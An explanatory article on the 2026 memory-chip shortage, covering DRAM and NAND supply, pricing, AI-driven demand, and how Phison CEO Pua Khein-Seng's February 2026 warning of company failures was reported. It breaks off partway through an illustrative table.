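# The Phison chief executive's February 2026 warning that the memory shortage could put companies out of business

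## Memory chips, the companies that make them, and Phison

On 13 February 2026 Pua Khein-Seng, chief executive of the Taiwanese storage-chip company Phison Electronics, agreed in a Taiwanese television interview that the shortage of memory chips could put some electronics companies out of business that year. The wording was largely the interviewer's. According to the American technology site The Verge, the interviewer asked whether companies might drop products or shut down in the second half of 2026, and Pua agreed that this would happen to those that could not get the components they needed. heise's *Phison CEO warns of manufacturer deaths and a long crisis*, which used machine translations checked by a native speaker, applies the warning mainly to small manufacturers.

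### DRAM, NAND flash and controllers

A phone or laptop contains two kinds of memory chip. DRAM (dynamic random-access memory, usually just called RAM) is the working memory. It holds the programs that are running and the data they are using, and the processor can reach any part of it in well under a microsecond. Each bit is a small electric charge in a capacitor. The charge leaks, so the chip has to refresh it many times a second, and the contents are lost when the power goes off. NAND flash is the storage, which holds the operating system, apps and photos. Its cells trap charge behind an insulating layer, where it stays for years without power. NAND flash costs much less per bit than DRAM, but it is far slower and its cells wear out with rewriting.

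When someone switches on a phone, the processor copies the operating system from NAND flash into DRAM and runs it from there. The phone needs both chips to start, as does a television, a router or the dashboard computer of a car. A manufacturer that is short of memory can fit less of it, redesign the circuit board around a different part, or wait, but it cannot leave out either kind or substitute one for the other. A shortage of a component that may cost only a few dollars can therefore stop a whole production line.

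DRAM comes in several forms. Desktop computers use DDR5 modules, while notebooks and smartphones use a low-power version, LPDDR5X. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is DRAM stacked vertically right beside an AI processor, which it supplies with data much faster than ordinary modules could. HBM takes more factory capacity per bit than ordinary DRAM, so a company that moves production to HBM makes fewer bits of memory in total.

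NAND flash needs a companion chip called a controller. A device can write data to flash in small pages but can erase it only in much larger blocks, some bits are read back incorrectly, and cells that are written too often fail early. The controller tracks where each piece of data is stored, corrects the errors and spreads writes across the cells so that they wear evenly. A solid-state drive (SSD), the usual storage in a laptop or server, consists of NAND flash chips and a controller, sometimes with a little DRAM. An eMMC is a smaller, cheaper version that combines NAND flash and a controller in a single package, which manufacturers solder into low-cost phones, televisions, routers and cars.

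### From memory maker to device maker

Memory makers are at the top of the supply chain and own the factories that make the chips. They include Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea, Micron and Sandisk in the United States, and Kioxia in Japan. Module makers, such as Team Group and Transcend in Taiwan, buy memory chips and turn them into RAM modules and drives. Device makers build phones, computers and televisions. The largest device makers negotiate directly with the memory makers, while small ones are more likely to buy from a module maker or distributor and so have lower priority for supply. Samsung does all three, making chips, drives and phones.

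A company's place in this chain matters a lot when chips are scarce. Heise found that prices in German shops had risen by about 50% for Samsung's SSDs of up to 2 terabytes, while some drives from Kingston, Lexar and Patriot, which don't make their own memory, had tripled in price. Credit used to help such companies. According to Pua, as reported by heise, a customer could receive chips, solder them onto drives, sell the drives and only then pay for the chips. A small firm could therefore run a drive business with little cash of its own, as long as its suppliers were willing to wait for payment.

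### A handful of suppliers

heise also states that Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron account for over 90% of the world's DRAM production. That was about right when Pua spoke. In the last quarter of 2025, according to figures from the Taiwanese research firm TrendForce that Evertiq (2026), an electronics trade publication, reported, SK Hynix had 32.1% of DRAM revenue and Micron 22.4%, and together with Samsung they had 90.5%. The proportion has since slipped. For the third quarter of 2026, Evertiq's *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026) gives TrendForce's shares as 37.8% for Samsung, 28.7% for SK Hynix and 20.6% for Micron, or 87.1% in all. The figure of about 95% in The Week's *RAMageddon is ravaging the tech industry* is above both.

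Most of the remainder belongs to the Chinese company CXMT. *中 CXMT, 3분기 D램 점유율 9%…1년 만에 두 배 가까이 성장* (박, 2026) cites the research firm Counterpoint as putting CXMT's share of DRAM revenue at 9% in the third quarter of 2026, up from 5% a year earlier. Three other suppliers, Nanya, Winbond and PSMC, took about 3% between them, according to TrendForce. They concentrate on older types of DRAM and are filling gaps left as the big three move to newer production processes. They are disproportionately important to makers of cheap devices, because such devices often use the older types.

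NAND flash has more main suppliers than DRAM, though three of them are the same companies. The table shows TrendForce's figures for DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026, from Evertiq, beside its figures for NAND flash revenue, from *D램 이어 낸드도 AI 특수…내년 생산량 절반 선점* (박, 2026).

| Company | DRAM revenue (US$ billion) | NAND flash revenue (US$ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Samsung | 72.8 | 28.0 |
| SK Hynix | 55.3 | 17.7 |
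| Micron | 39.8 | 14.5 |
| Kioxia | – | 15.0 |
| Sandisk | – | 11.0 |

TrendForce's list of five leaves out the Chinese maker YMTC, which Counterpoint includes. *Q3 2026 NAND Revenue Jumps 23% to a Record* (Choi, 2026) gives Counterpoint's revenue shares for the same quarter as 28% for Samsung, 19% for SK Hynix, 15% for Kioxia and 13% for YMTC. The top three hold 62% of the NAND flash market, compared with 87% for the top three in DRAM. The paper also gives shares by bits, which put YMTC third with 16%. YMTC's revenue share is lower because it sells little to servers and gets lower prices. Bit share is probably the better guide to who could supply a company that needs flash for an inexpensive phone.

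Not every buyer can turn to the Chinese makers. *The United States' Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes Micron, SK Hynix and Samsung as the only suppliers to the American market. It reports that technology firms and legislators have been asking the government to step in, including by looking to Chinese chips.

Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make both DRAM and NAND flash, so a shortage of one can spread to the other even if demand for the other has not changed. 박 reports that TrendForce attributes part of the tight supply of NAND flash to memory makers shifting capacity towards DRAM and HBM.

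### Contract prices and spot prices

News reports about "memory prices" can refer to contract prices or spot prices, which can be quite different. The contract price is negotiated between a memory maker and a large buyer, usually for a quarter at a time. The spot price is what a buyer pays on the open market for immediate delivery. Spot prices can change daily, and contract prices follow at the next round of talks. Large phone, computer and cloud companies buy mostly on contract. Smaller firms depend more on the spot market, so price rises affect them sooner, and they have no guaranteed volume.

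When memory prices are rising, settling a contract early favors the buyer. Micron's average DRAM price rose by about 17% in the last quarter of 2025, the smallest increase among the three big suppliers, while SK Hynix's rose by a percentage in the mid-twenties. According to Evertiq, TrendForce attributed Micron's smaller increase to its having settled contract prices earlier than its Korean competitors.

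Some buyers sign long-term agreements, which cover more than a year and may require payment before delivery. TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026* finds that these agreements are becoming more common among large buyers, who therefore rely less on the spot market. By late 2026, price ceilings in long-term agreements applied to nearly half of DRAM purchases by volume, according to TrendForce figures reported by Evertiq, and most NAND flash suppliers had already committed half of their 2027 capacity under such agreements.

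Such an agreement protects a large customer against shortages, but it leaves fewer chips for everyone else. A small device maker without one has to bid for what is left, and may find nothing to buy at all. Pua's warning that companies would fail if they could not get memory is at least as much about availability as about price.

### Why supply responds slowly

A new memory factory takes at least two years to go from announcement to output, and often much longer, whereas in most markets high prices bring in more supply within months. The company has to build the factory and its clean rooms, install and calibrate the machines, and run test wafers (the silicon discs from which chips are cut) until enough of the chips work. Customers test samples before placing large orders. Even in a finished factory, each wafer takes months to process. Chey Tae-won, chairman of the group that owns SK Hynix,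 has said that adding wafer capacity takes four or five years.

Micron's factory under construction in Idaho is due to open in mid-2027, but Christopher Moore, a Micron marketing vice president quoted in The Week, expected no "real output" before 2028. heise expected new plants to start production towards the end of 2027. In November, 凤凰网's *全球DRAM营收同比暴增369%* (2026) reported a later estimate from Counterpoint that the main new factories will begin production only in 2028. *Memory chip CEO warns 2027 shortage will be so bad* (Herbst, 2026) reports that the chief executive of Team Group, a module maker, thinks supply and demand are unlikely to balance before late 2028.

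A memory maker can add machines where it has spare clean-room space, or move to a newer process that fits more bits on each wafer. Both are quicker than building a new factory but add less output, and TrendForce expected both to raise DRAM shipments in the last quarter of 2026. A maker can also switch lines between products, but that increases the supply of one kind of memory by reducing the supply of another. So when Pua spoke in February 2026 about the second half of that year, the amount of memory the world would produce in those months was already close to fixed, though how it would be divided among buyers was still undecided.

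### Phison's place in the chain

Phison fits none of the three positions neatly. Its original product is the controller, and it has no memory factory. It also builds complete SSDs that other companies sell under their own brands, so a buyer may own a Phison drive without knowing it. Han (2026) reported in *Phison shifts to system AI solutions with 2027 memory crunch looming* that in June 2026 the company described itself as moving beyond components towards whole systems for AI.

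Tom's Hardware's *Phison CEO thinks NAND shortages could shut down entire consumer electronics companies* credits Phison with roughly 20% of the SSD controller market and 40% of the automotive storage market, along with a share of the server SSD market. The article does not give a source or year for these figures, or say whether they count units or revenue. They are good enough to show that Phison is a major supplier, but not to support much more than that.

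*Phison says AI demand could erase NAND memory's boom-and-bust cycle* (Han, 2026) describes Pua as the company's "founder and chief executive". His name appears in several forms, including K.S. Pua and Pan Chien-cheng, from the Chinese 潘健成. Evertiq's *Phison warns* (2026) refers to him as "Khein-Seng", as if that were his surname, but his family name is Pua.

Phison's two main lines of business expose it to a shortage in different ways. When it sells bare controllers, the customer supplies the NAND flash, but a customer that cannot find enough flash will order fewer controllers. To sell complete drives, Phison must buy the flash from a memory maker, in competition with far larger companies. Pua told his interviewer that Phison and many others had become "memory beggars". A company that sells drives can also gain from a shortage if prices rise after it buys the flash, because it can then sell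 the drives at the new price. Whether Phison gains overall depends on how much stock it holds and whether it can replace it.

Pua therefore both buys and sells memory. He hears the memory makers' terms when he buys and learns which customers are running short when he sells, so he was well placed to notice trouble among small manufacturers early. He also stood to gain if customers believed that memory would stay scarce, because worried customers order sooner and argue less about the price.

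The chief executive's direct experience is mostly of NAND flash, Phison's main business, so he knows about the flash shortage much more directly than the DRAM shortage, on which he is one well-connected observer among many. Evertiq and The Verge both wrote of a "RAM shortage", which most readers would take to mean DRAM, while Tom's Hardware presented the same interview as a warning about NAND flash.

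## From glut to shortage, 2023 to January 2026

In early 2023 memory makers had far more chips than they could sell, a surplus that went back to the pandemic. When people started working and studying from home in 2020, sales of laptops and servers jumped, and companies afraid of running out of parts ordered much more than they needed. *Memory Mania* (Patel, Wang and Xie, 2026), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, describes customers ordering years ahead and placing the same order two or three times, until memory makers could not tell real demand from panic buying. DRAM prices peaked in 2021. After that, households that had just bought a laptop did not need another, and companies with full warehouses stopped ordering.

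### The slump of 2022 and 2023

Memory makers react as slowly to falling demand as to rising demand. Most of the cost of a memory chip is the factory and its machines, which the company has already paid for by the time demand drops. It therefore makes sense to keep producing as long as a chip sells for more than its cash cost, which is what the company still has to spend on things like materials, power and wages. Memory makers also keep upgrading to denser processes during a downturn, as Patel and colleagues point out, so each wafer yields more bits while demand is weak.

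NAND flash prices fell below that floor in October 2022. Han and Shen, in *NAND flash prices fall below cash cost, says Phison CEO*, reported Pua's view that suppliers were selling below cash cost and that the market was therefore near its bottom. At such prices a maker loses money on every additional chip, and suppliers responded with aggressive production cuts, according to StorageNewsletter.

The cuts took most of a year to work. In the first quarter of 2023 the average price of NAND flash fell another 15%, yet buyers bought only 2.1% more bits. *Total NAND Flash Revenue Falls 16.1% in 1Q23* (Lin, 2023) put the industry's revenue for the quarter at about $8.63 billion, roughly a tenth of what the five largest suppliers took in during the third quarter of 2026. In *Phison Chief Warns of Bankruptcies in the NAND Industry*, Shilov cites estimates that Kioxia, Micron, Samsung, SK Hynix and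 Western Digital had together lost over $10 billion on flash. He doesn't say who made the estimates or exactly what period they cover, so the figure is only a rough guide.

In spring 2023, TrendForce expected flash prices to keep falling, then possibly recover in the fourth quarter, according to TechPowerUp. Prices roughly followed that forecast. According to SemiMedia's *Phison* (2023), Pua told an interviewer in November that the cuts had pushed prices up and that he expected a shortage in 2024.

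The slump also held back later supply. Patel and colleagues find that DRAM makers had already become wary of building new factories after a downturn in 2018 and 2019, and preferred to upgrade the ones they had. Pua has said much the same about flash. A factory that a company decided not to build in 2023 could have been shipping chips by late 2025 or 2026.

### Pua's first warning of bankruptcies

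Pua had already warned of bankruptcies in spring 2023, when memory prices were too low. Shilov's article and T0@st's *Phison Boss Wary of NAND Industry Weaknesses* both summarize a report in the Taiwanese trade paper DigiTimes. Pua said further cuts in flash prices were not viable and some suppliers might go bankrupt if prices kept falling. T0@st adds that Pua thought closures could disrupt supply chains. Shilov notes that Pua did not specify whether he meant the companies that make flash or the ones that buy it to build drives.

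In a slump, a memory maker or a drive builder could fail with plenty of product because it cannot sell that product for enough to cover its costs. A memory maker selling below cash cost uses up its reserves with every wafer. A drive builder buys chips a few months before it sells the finished drive, so its stock loses value as prices fall.

In the 2026 warning, the company at risk may have a profitable design and a full order book, but it can't ship anything without memory and still has to pay rent and wages. It may also need a lot of cash up front, since some suppliers were by then asking for three years' payment in advance, according to Wccftech's *DRAM NAND shortages will extend beyond 2030 warns Phison CEO*. The two warnings also call for opposite remedies, because lower output rescued the memory makers in 2023 but would have made matters worse for all their customers in 2026.

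The 2023 version had good precedent. The DRAM industry had about 20 significant suppliers in the mid-1990s and has three or four today, and Patel and colleagues attribute most of that decline to price slumps. But all five big flash makers survived this time and are still in the business, with Western Digital's flash operation now named Sandisk. Pua had called the losses a short-term problem.

He also had a commercial reason to want prices to stop falling. Phison said at the same time that it would make no more price cuts, to protect its gross margin, which at 31.78% was already above its long-term target of about 27%. Phison does best when prices are firm but its customers can still afford drives, so he does not always argue for higher prices. In 2024, as the market recovered, he asked the memory makers to end their production cuts because expensive drives would put buyers off, according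 to Tom's Hardware's *Soaring SSD prices could hobble NAND flash industry with reduced demand*.

### How HBM displaced ordinary DRAM

While the memory makers were recovering, demand grew rapidly for AI processors, which need HBM. They could charge far more for HBM than for the DRAM in a laptop. According to Pua, Micron and SK Hynix redirected much of their investment to HBM in 2023 because the margins were so attractive.

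Micron told investors in March 2024 that HBM3E, then the newest generation of HBM, takes about three times as many wafers as DDR5 to produce the same number of bits on the same process. Suppose a factory processes 100,000 wafers a month, all for DDR5, and moves 30,000 of them to HBM3E. Those 30,000 wafers now yield as many bits as 10,000 did before. The factory's total output of bits falls by 20% and its output of DDR5 by 30%, though it still processes the same number of wafers.

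Part of the reason is that an HBM chip needs room for the vertical connections through the stack and for a very wide interface to the processor, so fewer chips fit on a wafer. Stacking also wastes good chips, because one failed bond can ruin the whole stack. If each layer of a 12-layer stack has a 99% chance of bonding properly, only about 89% of the stacks will work. Micron expected the ratio to be even higher for the next generation, HBM4.

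Denser processes offset some of this. Samsung's newest DRAM process, 1c, gets about 70% more bits from a wafer than its 1a process, according to Patel and colleagues. By September 2025, however, Samsung was reportedly aiming to use 60,000 wafers a month of 1c capacity for HBM4. If so, some of the production lines that could have added most to the supply of ordinary DRAM were being set aside to make memory for AI processors.

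The servers that house AI processors also need a lot of ordinary DRAM. SemiWiki mentions an Nvidia processor for the Chinese market that would use graphics memory instead of HBM because of American export controls. Graphics memory is another kind of DRAM, and making more of it leaves less capacity for the DRAM in PCs and phones.

### NAND flash moves to data centers

HBM contains no NAND flash, so the flash shortage needs a further explanation. Part of the reason is that manufacturers shifted flash capacity to DRAM. In November 2025, Simon Chen, chairman of the module maker ADATA, told DigiTimes that they did so because DRAM was highly profitable, according to NewMaxx (2025) in *DRAM and NAND shortages intensify, forcing major manufacturers to ration shipments*. TrendForce also expected spending on flash production to rise only about 5%, from $21.1 billion in 2025 to $22.2 billion in 2026,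 even though flash was already in short supply. Borecraft's *Memory and SSD shortages extending to 2028* attributes this small increase to Samsung and SK Hynix holding back on flash in favor of HBM and DRAM.

Data centers meanwhile wanted much more flash. They had kept most of their data on hard disks, which are cheaper, but by autumn 2025 some hard-disk suppliers were quoting delivery times of more than a year. Cloud companies turned to large SSDs built from QLC flash, which stores four bits in each cell and so costs less per bit than other kinds. According to SemiWiki, demand for these drives was expected to double in 2026, and new orders from cloud companies already exceeded total data-center SSD demand in 2025.

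Memory makers filled these orders first and retired older production lines sooner than their customers had expected. This hurt makers of cheap and long-lived products most, because a router or a car may use the same small flash chip for many years. Prices of MLC flash, an older type that stores two bits per cell, doubled. In November 2025 the contract price of some flash wafers rose by more than 60% in one month. The steepest increase was for 512-gigabit chips of TLC flash (three bits per cell), a fairly small size by then. A little earlier, the price of DDR4, the generation of DRAM before DDR5, had also risen, so steeply that Morgan Stanley analysts called the rally "crazy".

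### OpenAI's letters of intent

On 1 October 2025, OpenAI announced that Samsung and SK Hynix would supply memory for Stargate, the $500 billion data-center project it is developing with SoftBank and Oracle. Within days, technology sites reported that OpenAI might take 40% of the world's DRAM.

The companies' own statements commit them to much less. OpenAI (2025) said Samsung and SK Hynix planned to raise production to a target of 900,000 wafer starts a month. SK Group (2025) called its document a letter of intent, put OpenAI's demand for HBM at "up to" 900,000 wafers a month, and left the actual volumes to later talks. Such a letter records what two companies hope to do and doesn't oblige OpenAI to buy anything. A year later, Jie (2026), in *Altman bets on Samsung, SK as AI race intensifies*, still described the figure as a production target and not a binding order.

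The 40% comes from a simple division. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's Stargate project to consume up to 40% of global DRAM output* took the world's DRAM capacity in 2024, 2.07 million wafers a month, added the 8.7% growth that analysts predicted for 2025, and divided 900,000 by the resulting 2.25 million. The arithmetic is right, but the two numbers may belong to different years. Reuters' *OpenAI’s Stargate project taps Samsung, SK Hynix for chip supply* (2025) quotes a South Korean presidential adviser, Kim Yong-beom, as saying that OpenAI was seeking to order 900,000 wafers in 2029. By then total capacity should be larger. (Kim's remark could even refer to a whole year's order, or 75,000 wafers a month, though both companies' statements give a monthly figure.)

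The 40% figure is also a share of wafers, not of memory. If all 900,000 wafers went to HBM at Micron's ratio of three to one, and the rest of the world's capacity went to ordinary DRAM, OpenAI would have 40% of the wafers but only about 18% of the bits. The share of wafers is what matters to a phone maker, because it measures the capacity no longer available for ordinary DRAM.

No one could have filled such an order in 2025. SK Group described 900,000 wafers as more than twice the industry's HBM capacity, and TrendForce's *OpenAI’s Stargate 900k DRAM Wafers Could Hit 40% of Global Output* put SK Hynix's share of that capacity at about 160,000. So the letters can't have caused the price rises of late 2025 by taking chips off the market, though they may have done so by alarming other buyers. The Deep Dive's *OpenAI Locked Up 40% of Global RAM With No Obligation to Buy* argues that even a non-binding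 demand on this scale changed the memory makers' priorities, and that the demand began to unravel in March 2026, when OpenAI and Oracle dropped plans to expand their data center in Abilene, Texas.

That probably gives the letters too much weight. Flash and DDR4 prices were already climbing in September 2025, before anyone had signed the letters. If the shortage had depended mainly on OpenAI's intentions, it should have eased once OpenAI scaled back, but DRAM revenue still grew by almost 25% in the third quarter of 2026.

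Orders from the hyperscalers are a better explanation. In December 2025, Reuters' sources said Amazon, Microsoft and Meta had placed open-ended orders with memory makers, offering to buy as much as the makers could deliver at any price. After filling an ordinary order, which sets a quantity and a price, a maker can sell its remaining chips to other customers. An open-ended order leaves none to sell until the hyperscaler has enough, so a small manufacturer has to offer the memory maker a better deal than Microsoft does. Memory makers also have some reason to be cautious, because it is as hard to judge real demand from unlimited orders as it was from the duplicate orders placed during the pandemic.

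### Micron gives up Crucial

In December 2025 Micron announced that it would close Crucial, the 29-year-old brand under which it sold RAM modules and SSDs to consumers. It attributed the decision to the growth of AI data centers and said it wanted to improve supply to its larger customers. Micron planned to keep shipping Crucial products until February 2026.

Micron stopped selling finished products to the public, a small part of its business, which freed the chips for customers who paid more or bought in bulk. The Deep Dive overstates this change when it says Micron redirected all of its wafers to businesses and data centers. Micron still sells memory to phone and computer manufacturers.

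Still, the decision shows how far the memory makers' priorities had moved. Micron made its own chips and never had to compete for supply, yet it concluded that consumer modules and drives were not a worthwhile use of them. Its exit left shoppers with one fewer brand that had its own source of memory. The independent module makers lost a competitor but still had to buy their chips from Micron and its few rivals.

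### Pua's ten-year forecast

The day after the Stargate announcement, Pua made his most ambitious prediction in an interview published by Tech Taiwan, the technology newsletter of the Taiwanese magazine *CommonWealth*. According to *The Memory Supercycle* (Chen, 2025), he expected severe shortages of NAND flash in 2026 and tight supply for the next ten years. Later articles often applied the forecast to memory in general, though he was talking about flash.

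3DTested's *Phison CEO claims NAND shortage could last a staggering 10 years* sets out Pua's reasoning. He said that whenever flash makers had invested more in the past, prices had collapsed and they had never earned the money back, so they slowed their spending from about 2019. He distinguished between training AI models, which needs HBM and little flash, and inference, the everyday running of a finished model for its users. Cloud companies have to earn back what they spent on training by attracting users, who create data that needs storage. He also expected SSDs, which he said held about 20% of the data in data centers, to end up holding 80% to 100% of it.

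The last step alone, going from 20% to 80%, would quadruple the flash in data centers even if the total amount of data never grew. But data centers will only switch if flash is affordable, and Pua expected SSD prices to take five to eight years to fall to those of hard disks. A ten-year shortage makes that less likely. If flash stays scarce and expensive, data centers have good reason to keep their hard disks, and part of the demand behind the forecast never arrives. Club386's *NAND shortages could last a decade because of AI data centre demand* points to Western Digital, which had given up flash to concentrate on hard disks, partly because of AI.

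Others in the industry expected a much shorter shortage. Arthur Chiao, chairman of the Taiwanese memory maker Winbond, said on 18 October that supply and demand would rebalance within two or three years as suppliers expanded (NewMaxx, 2025, *Winbond chairman says memory supply-demand will rebalance in 2-3 years*). His view deserves some weight because Winbond gains when customers believe that memory will stay scarce. It also fits the industry's history better, since earlier booms peaked and turned within a year or two. Patel and colleagues describe that pattern but expected this boom to be larger and longer.

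Pua's earlier forecasts are also a reason for caution. As recently as March 2025, Phison expected flash prices to rise only until the third quarter of that year, according to Wang and Chen in *NAND production cuts impact persist*. Within seven months, the forecast had lengthened from two quarters to ten years. Demand had changed in that time, but Phison's shares had also risen by 67% in the month before the interview. By November Pua was predicting a shortage lasting several years, which is easier to defend. He said that new production lines would not start before late 2027 and that most flash makers had already sold their output for 2026.

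### Prices by January 2026

The price of a one-terabit TLC flash chip rose from $4.80 in July 2025 to $10.70 in November, according to figures from Pua that Han reported in *NAND prices double in six months; Phison CEO predicts years-long shortages*. A one-terabyte drive needs eight of these chips, so the cost of its flash rose from about $38 to about $86, not counting the controller, assembly or profit. Phison had secured most of its flash for 2026 during a quiet period in mid-2025, and it was now cutting back on sales to retailers in favor of business customers.

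DRAM prices rose even more, by 172% over 2025 according to one widely repeated figure. An increase of that size would make a $10 chip cost about $27. Prices of popular DDR5 modules more than doubled in some shops in Tokyo's Akihabara electronics district, where retailers limited how many each customer could buy.

Pua told DigiTimes in January that flash prices were still rising and that large server customers were now approaching Phison for help in securing supply. According to the same report, which NewMaxx (2026) relayed in *NAND shortages help Phison to enter US server supply chain*, the consumer market could no longer bear the cost. On 6 February, a week before Pua's television interview, Patel and colleagues wrote that memory prices were doubling again and were not yet close to their peak.

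## The television interview of 13 February 2026

Pua gave the interview on 年代向錢看, a Taiwanese television talk show about finance hosted by Ningguan Chen. The title is a pun, because 向錢看 ("look towards the money") sounds the same as the Chinese for "look ahead". *Phison Electronics* (SEMIVISION, 2026) translates the title as *Time to Make Money*, and *Phison CEO warns* (Rocky, 2026) translates it as *Money Watch*. Some articles call the show ChenTalkShow, which is the name of its YouTube channel.

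Reports also disagree about which channel aired the interview. *The RAM crunch could kill products and even entire companies*, Hollister's article for The Verge, names Next TV, while Tom's Hardware names Era News. ERA Communications owns both channels, having bought Next TV in 2013. Era News is probably right, because the programme's title begins with 年代, Era's Chinese name.

The video is just over an hour long and in Chinese, without English subtitles. Its title, which appears in PC Gamer's *Many consumer electronics manufacturers 'will go bankrupt or exit product lines'*, translates roughly as "Exclusive interview with Phison's chief executive, AI is an essential need, memory is badly short, buyers must pay three years' cash in advance". The title doesn't mention bankruptcies, and the programme's staff evidently considered the prepayment the main news.

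### From a post on X to the English-language press

On 14 February an X user called 駿HaYaO (@QQ_Timmy) posted a summary of the interview in Chinese as numbered conclusions. ProPakistani's *AI boom could wipe out consumer electronics firms by 2026* (2026) reproduces the start of the post. The summary's second conclusion begins 消費電子將大量死亡, literally "consumer electronics will die in large numbers". This is the X user's wording, condensed from an hour of conversation.

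Several sites then published machine translations of this post. In PC Gamer's version, consumer electronics "will see a large number of failures". The FPS Review's *Phison CEO Claims DRAM/NAND Pricing and Supply Issues* refers to a large number of consumer electronics *companies* failing, which is more specific than the Chinese text. Zuhair's Wccftech article, *DRAM & NAND Shortages Will Extend Beyond 2030, Warns Phison CEO*, refers to many companies shutting down or leaving product lines. All three accounts are based on one person's notes, so they are not independent reports of what Pua said.

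PC Gamer had published its article by 16 February, when NewMaxx (2026) linked to it in *Many consumer electronics manufacturers ‘will go bankrupt or exit product lines’*. PC Gamer told readers that it could not confirm Pua's exact words, but other outlets soon dropped this caution. OC3D's *"Vendors will go bankrupt" Phison CEO warns* put the translated summary in quotation marks above Pua's name and credited PC Gamer with the translation. Zuhair and The FPS Review also printed parts of the summary as direct quotations from Pua.

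The translations date the failures "from the end of this year to 2026", an obvious mistake because the interview was recorded in February 2026. Rocky, who writes for a Taiwanese technology site, dates them from the second half of 2026, as do Hollister and Tom's Hardware.

Four accounts rely less on the X post. Hollister asked Chinese speakers to confirm parts of the machine translation, and heise had a native speaker confirm the passages it used. Tom's Hardware reports remarks and anecdotes missing from the translated summaries, so its writer evidently went back to the interview, though the article doesn't identify the translator. SEMIVISION, a semiconductor newsletter, published its account on 14 February, the same day as the post, and describes it as adapted and expanded from the episode. The account mixes Pua's statements with material from elsewhere, such as a chart from the bank Citigroup,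 so it is better evidence for the figures than for his exact words.

Rocky also appears to have watched the programme and recommends that readers watch it. However, the English edition of the article reads like a machine translation and gives Pua's name as Pan Jiancheng. If Rocky, SEMIVISION and heise all give the same number, Pua probably said it.

### Closures and dropped products

Chen raised the subject of closures in a question, and Pua agreed, on the condition that the companies could not secure enough memory. Evertiq cites The Verge for this but omits the question, so the whole prediction appears to be Pua's own. None of the accounts has Pua naming a company at risk or estimating how many would close. He may not have considered either, since he was agreeing with a question put to him on television.

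His unprompted remarks were just as bleak. According to Tom's Hardware, Pua described a meeting in China at which phone and car companies pleaded with suppliers for flash. He concluded that if companies of that size had to plead, smaller ones might get nothing. He said that "consumer electronics are finished" and that there would be many victims in the second half of the year. He also repeated a grim joke he makes to clients, that anyone who found the first quarter really painful would be jumping off a building by December. So the idea in the question was not new to him, and "Pua agreed" is a fair description as long as the condition is included.

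The condition affects which closures would count towards the prediction. Suppose a television brand can buy all the memory it wants, but only at a price that forces it to charge more than its customers will pay. If it closes, the shortage is the cause, but the brand isn't strictly the kind of company Pua was talking about. The prediction also covers two very different outcomes, going out of business and dropping products. A company can drop a cheap tablet from its range as an ordinary business decision and stay profitable.

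In Zuhair's translation of the X summary, low-margin brands will leave the market in large numbers during the second half of 2026, and low-end products will disappear until supply recovers. One reason, according to Notebookcheck's *Many consumer electronics companies may end up bankrupt this year*, is that memory and storage make up more than 20% of the materials cost of a smartphone, but only 5 or 6% of the cost in the server market. If the price of memory doubles and nothing else changes, the phone costs at least 20% more to make and the server about 5 or 6% more. The server's buyer will hardly notice, but a phone maker with a 5% margin will lose money on every phone unless it can raise its price.

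### Unfilled orders and the price of eMMC

Tom's Hardware and SEMIVISION both reported Pua as saying that customers were receiving less than 30% of their orders. It isn't clear whether he meant only what Phison was delivering to its customers or what those customers were getting from all their suppliers combined.

In either case the figure probably makes the shortage look worse than it was. A company that expects to receive a third of what it orders has good reason to order three times what it needs, as many did during the pandemic. If it needs 100,000 chips, orders 300,000 and receives 90,000, it has received only 30% of its order but 90% of what it needs.

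The X summary also gives a gap of 10 to 20% between supply and demand. Even a fairly modest shortage like this can leave some customers 70% short, which could ruin them, if larger buyers are supplied first. Suppose total supply is 15% below demand, small buyers account for a fifth of demand, and large buyers get everything they want. For every 100 units of total demand, the small buyers want 20 and get 5, leaving them 75% short.

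SEMIVISION reports that Phison also struggled to find DRAM for an expansion involving 800 test servers. Distributors had none left, so the company had to negotiate directly with the memory makers.

Pua said the price of an 8-gigabyte eMMC, the storage package used in cheap devices, had risen from $1.50 to $20, about 13 times as much. SEMIVISION dates the lower price to early 2025. For versions certified for cars, heise gives $30 and SEMIVISION gives $24 to $30. The accounts agree on $1.50 and $20 but do not specify whether these are contract prices, spot prices or quotations to Phison. According to Tom's Hardware, the chips were hard to find even at $20, so perhaps few were sold at that price.

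The rise is a poor guide to flash prices in general. In November 2025 Pua quoted a price of $10.70 for a one-terabit chip, which holds 16 times as much as this eMMC. At that rate, 8 gigabytes of flash would cost about 67 cents. Prices had risen further by February, and an eMMC also contains a controller, but neither comes close to explaining a price of $20. The eMMC probably cost so much because it uses small, older flash chips that memory makers were phasing out. A router maker can't buy part of a modern chip instead, and a package with far more storage may not work with its existing design.

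Paying $30 for a chip instead of a few dollars adds almost nothing to the cost of a car. On a router that sells for $40, an $18.50 increase in the price of one part would turn the profit into a loss. A carmaker and a router maker may want much the same chip, and the carmaker can easily outbid the router maker for it.

The forecast that retail prices would rise by up to 50% comes from Pua's interview with Free Malaysia Today, published on 25 February. Writers have often attributed it to the television interview, but none of the accounts of the programme contains it. Morales's *Phison CEO says that NAND prices hiked by around 50 percent overnight* uses the same figure for the price Phison pays for flash, rather than the retail price of devices.

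### Three years' payment in advance

Tom's Hardware reports Pua as saying that one of the three major makers of NAND flash was demanding three years' payment up front, in cash. Rocky also has a single memory maker making the demand. In SEMIVISION, PC Gamer and Zuhair it becomes memory makers in general. The difference may come from the Chinese. The X summary uses the word 原廠, "original manufacturer", which has the same form whether it refers to one company or several, so the translator has to choose. One company is the safer reading. (Zuhair's "foundries" is also misleading. A foundry, such as TSMC, makes chips that other companies have designed, whereas memory makers sell their own.)

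It is less certain how much the buyer had to pay in advance. The video's title refers to three years' cash. heise describes customers paying in advance, "sometimes with three-year framework agreements", under which a buyer might pay for each delivery only shortly before it arrives. That would be far easier to finance than paying for three years of chips at once. Chen remarked that not even TSMC had asked Nvidia for so much, which suggests that the host, at least, understood Pua to mean payment for all three years at once.

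Small manufacturers used to rely on credit, but under either arrangement they have to pay before they have anything to sell.

An invented company shows how much this matters. All the figures are illustrative except the two eMMC prices. The company makes 10,000 media players a month, each with an 8-gigabyte eMMC, and sells them to shops for $70. The eMMC costs $20 and everything else, including wages and rent, costs $40, leaving a profit of $10 per player, or $100,000 a month. The shops pay two months after the chips arrive at the factory. The table shows how much cash the company needs for its flash under different payment terms, at the old and new prices.

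| When the company pays for its flash | eMMC at $1.50 | eMMC at $20 |
|---|---|---|
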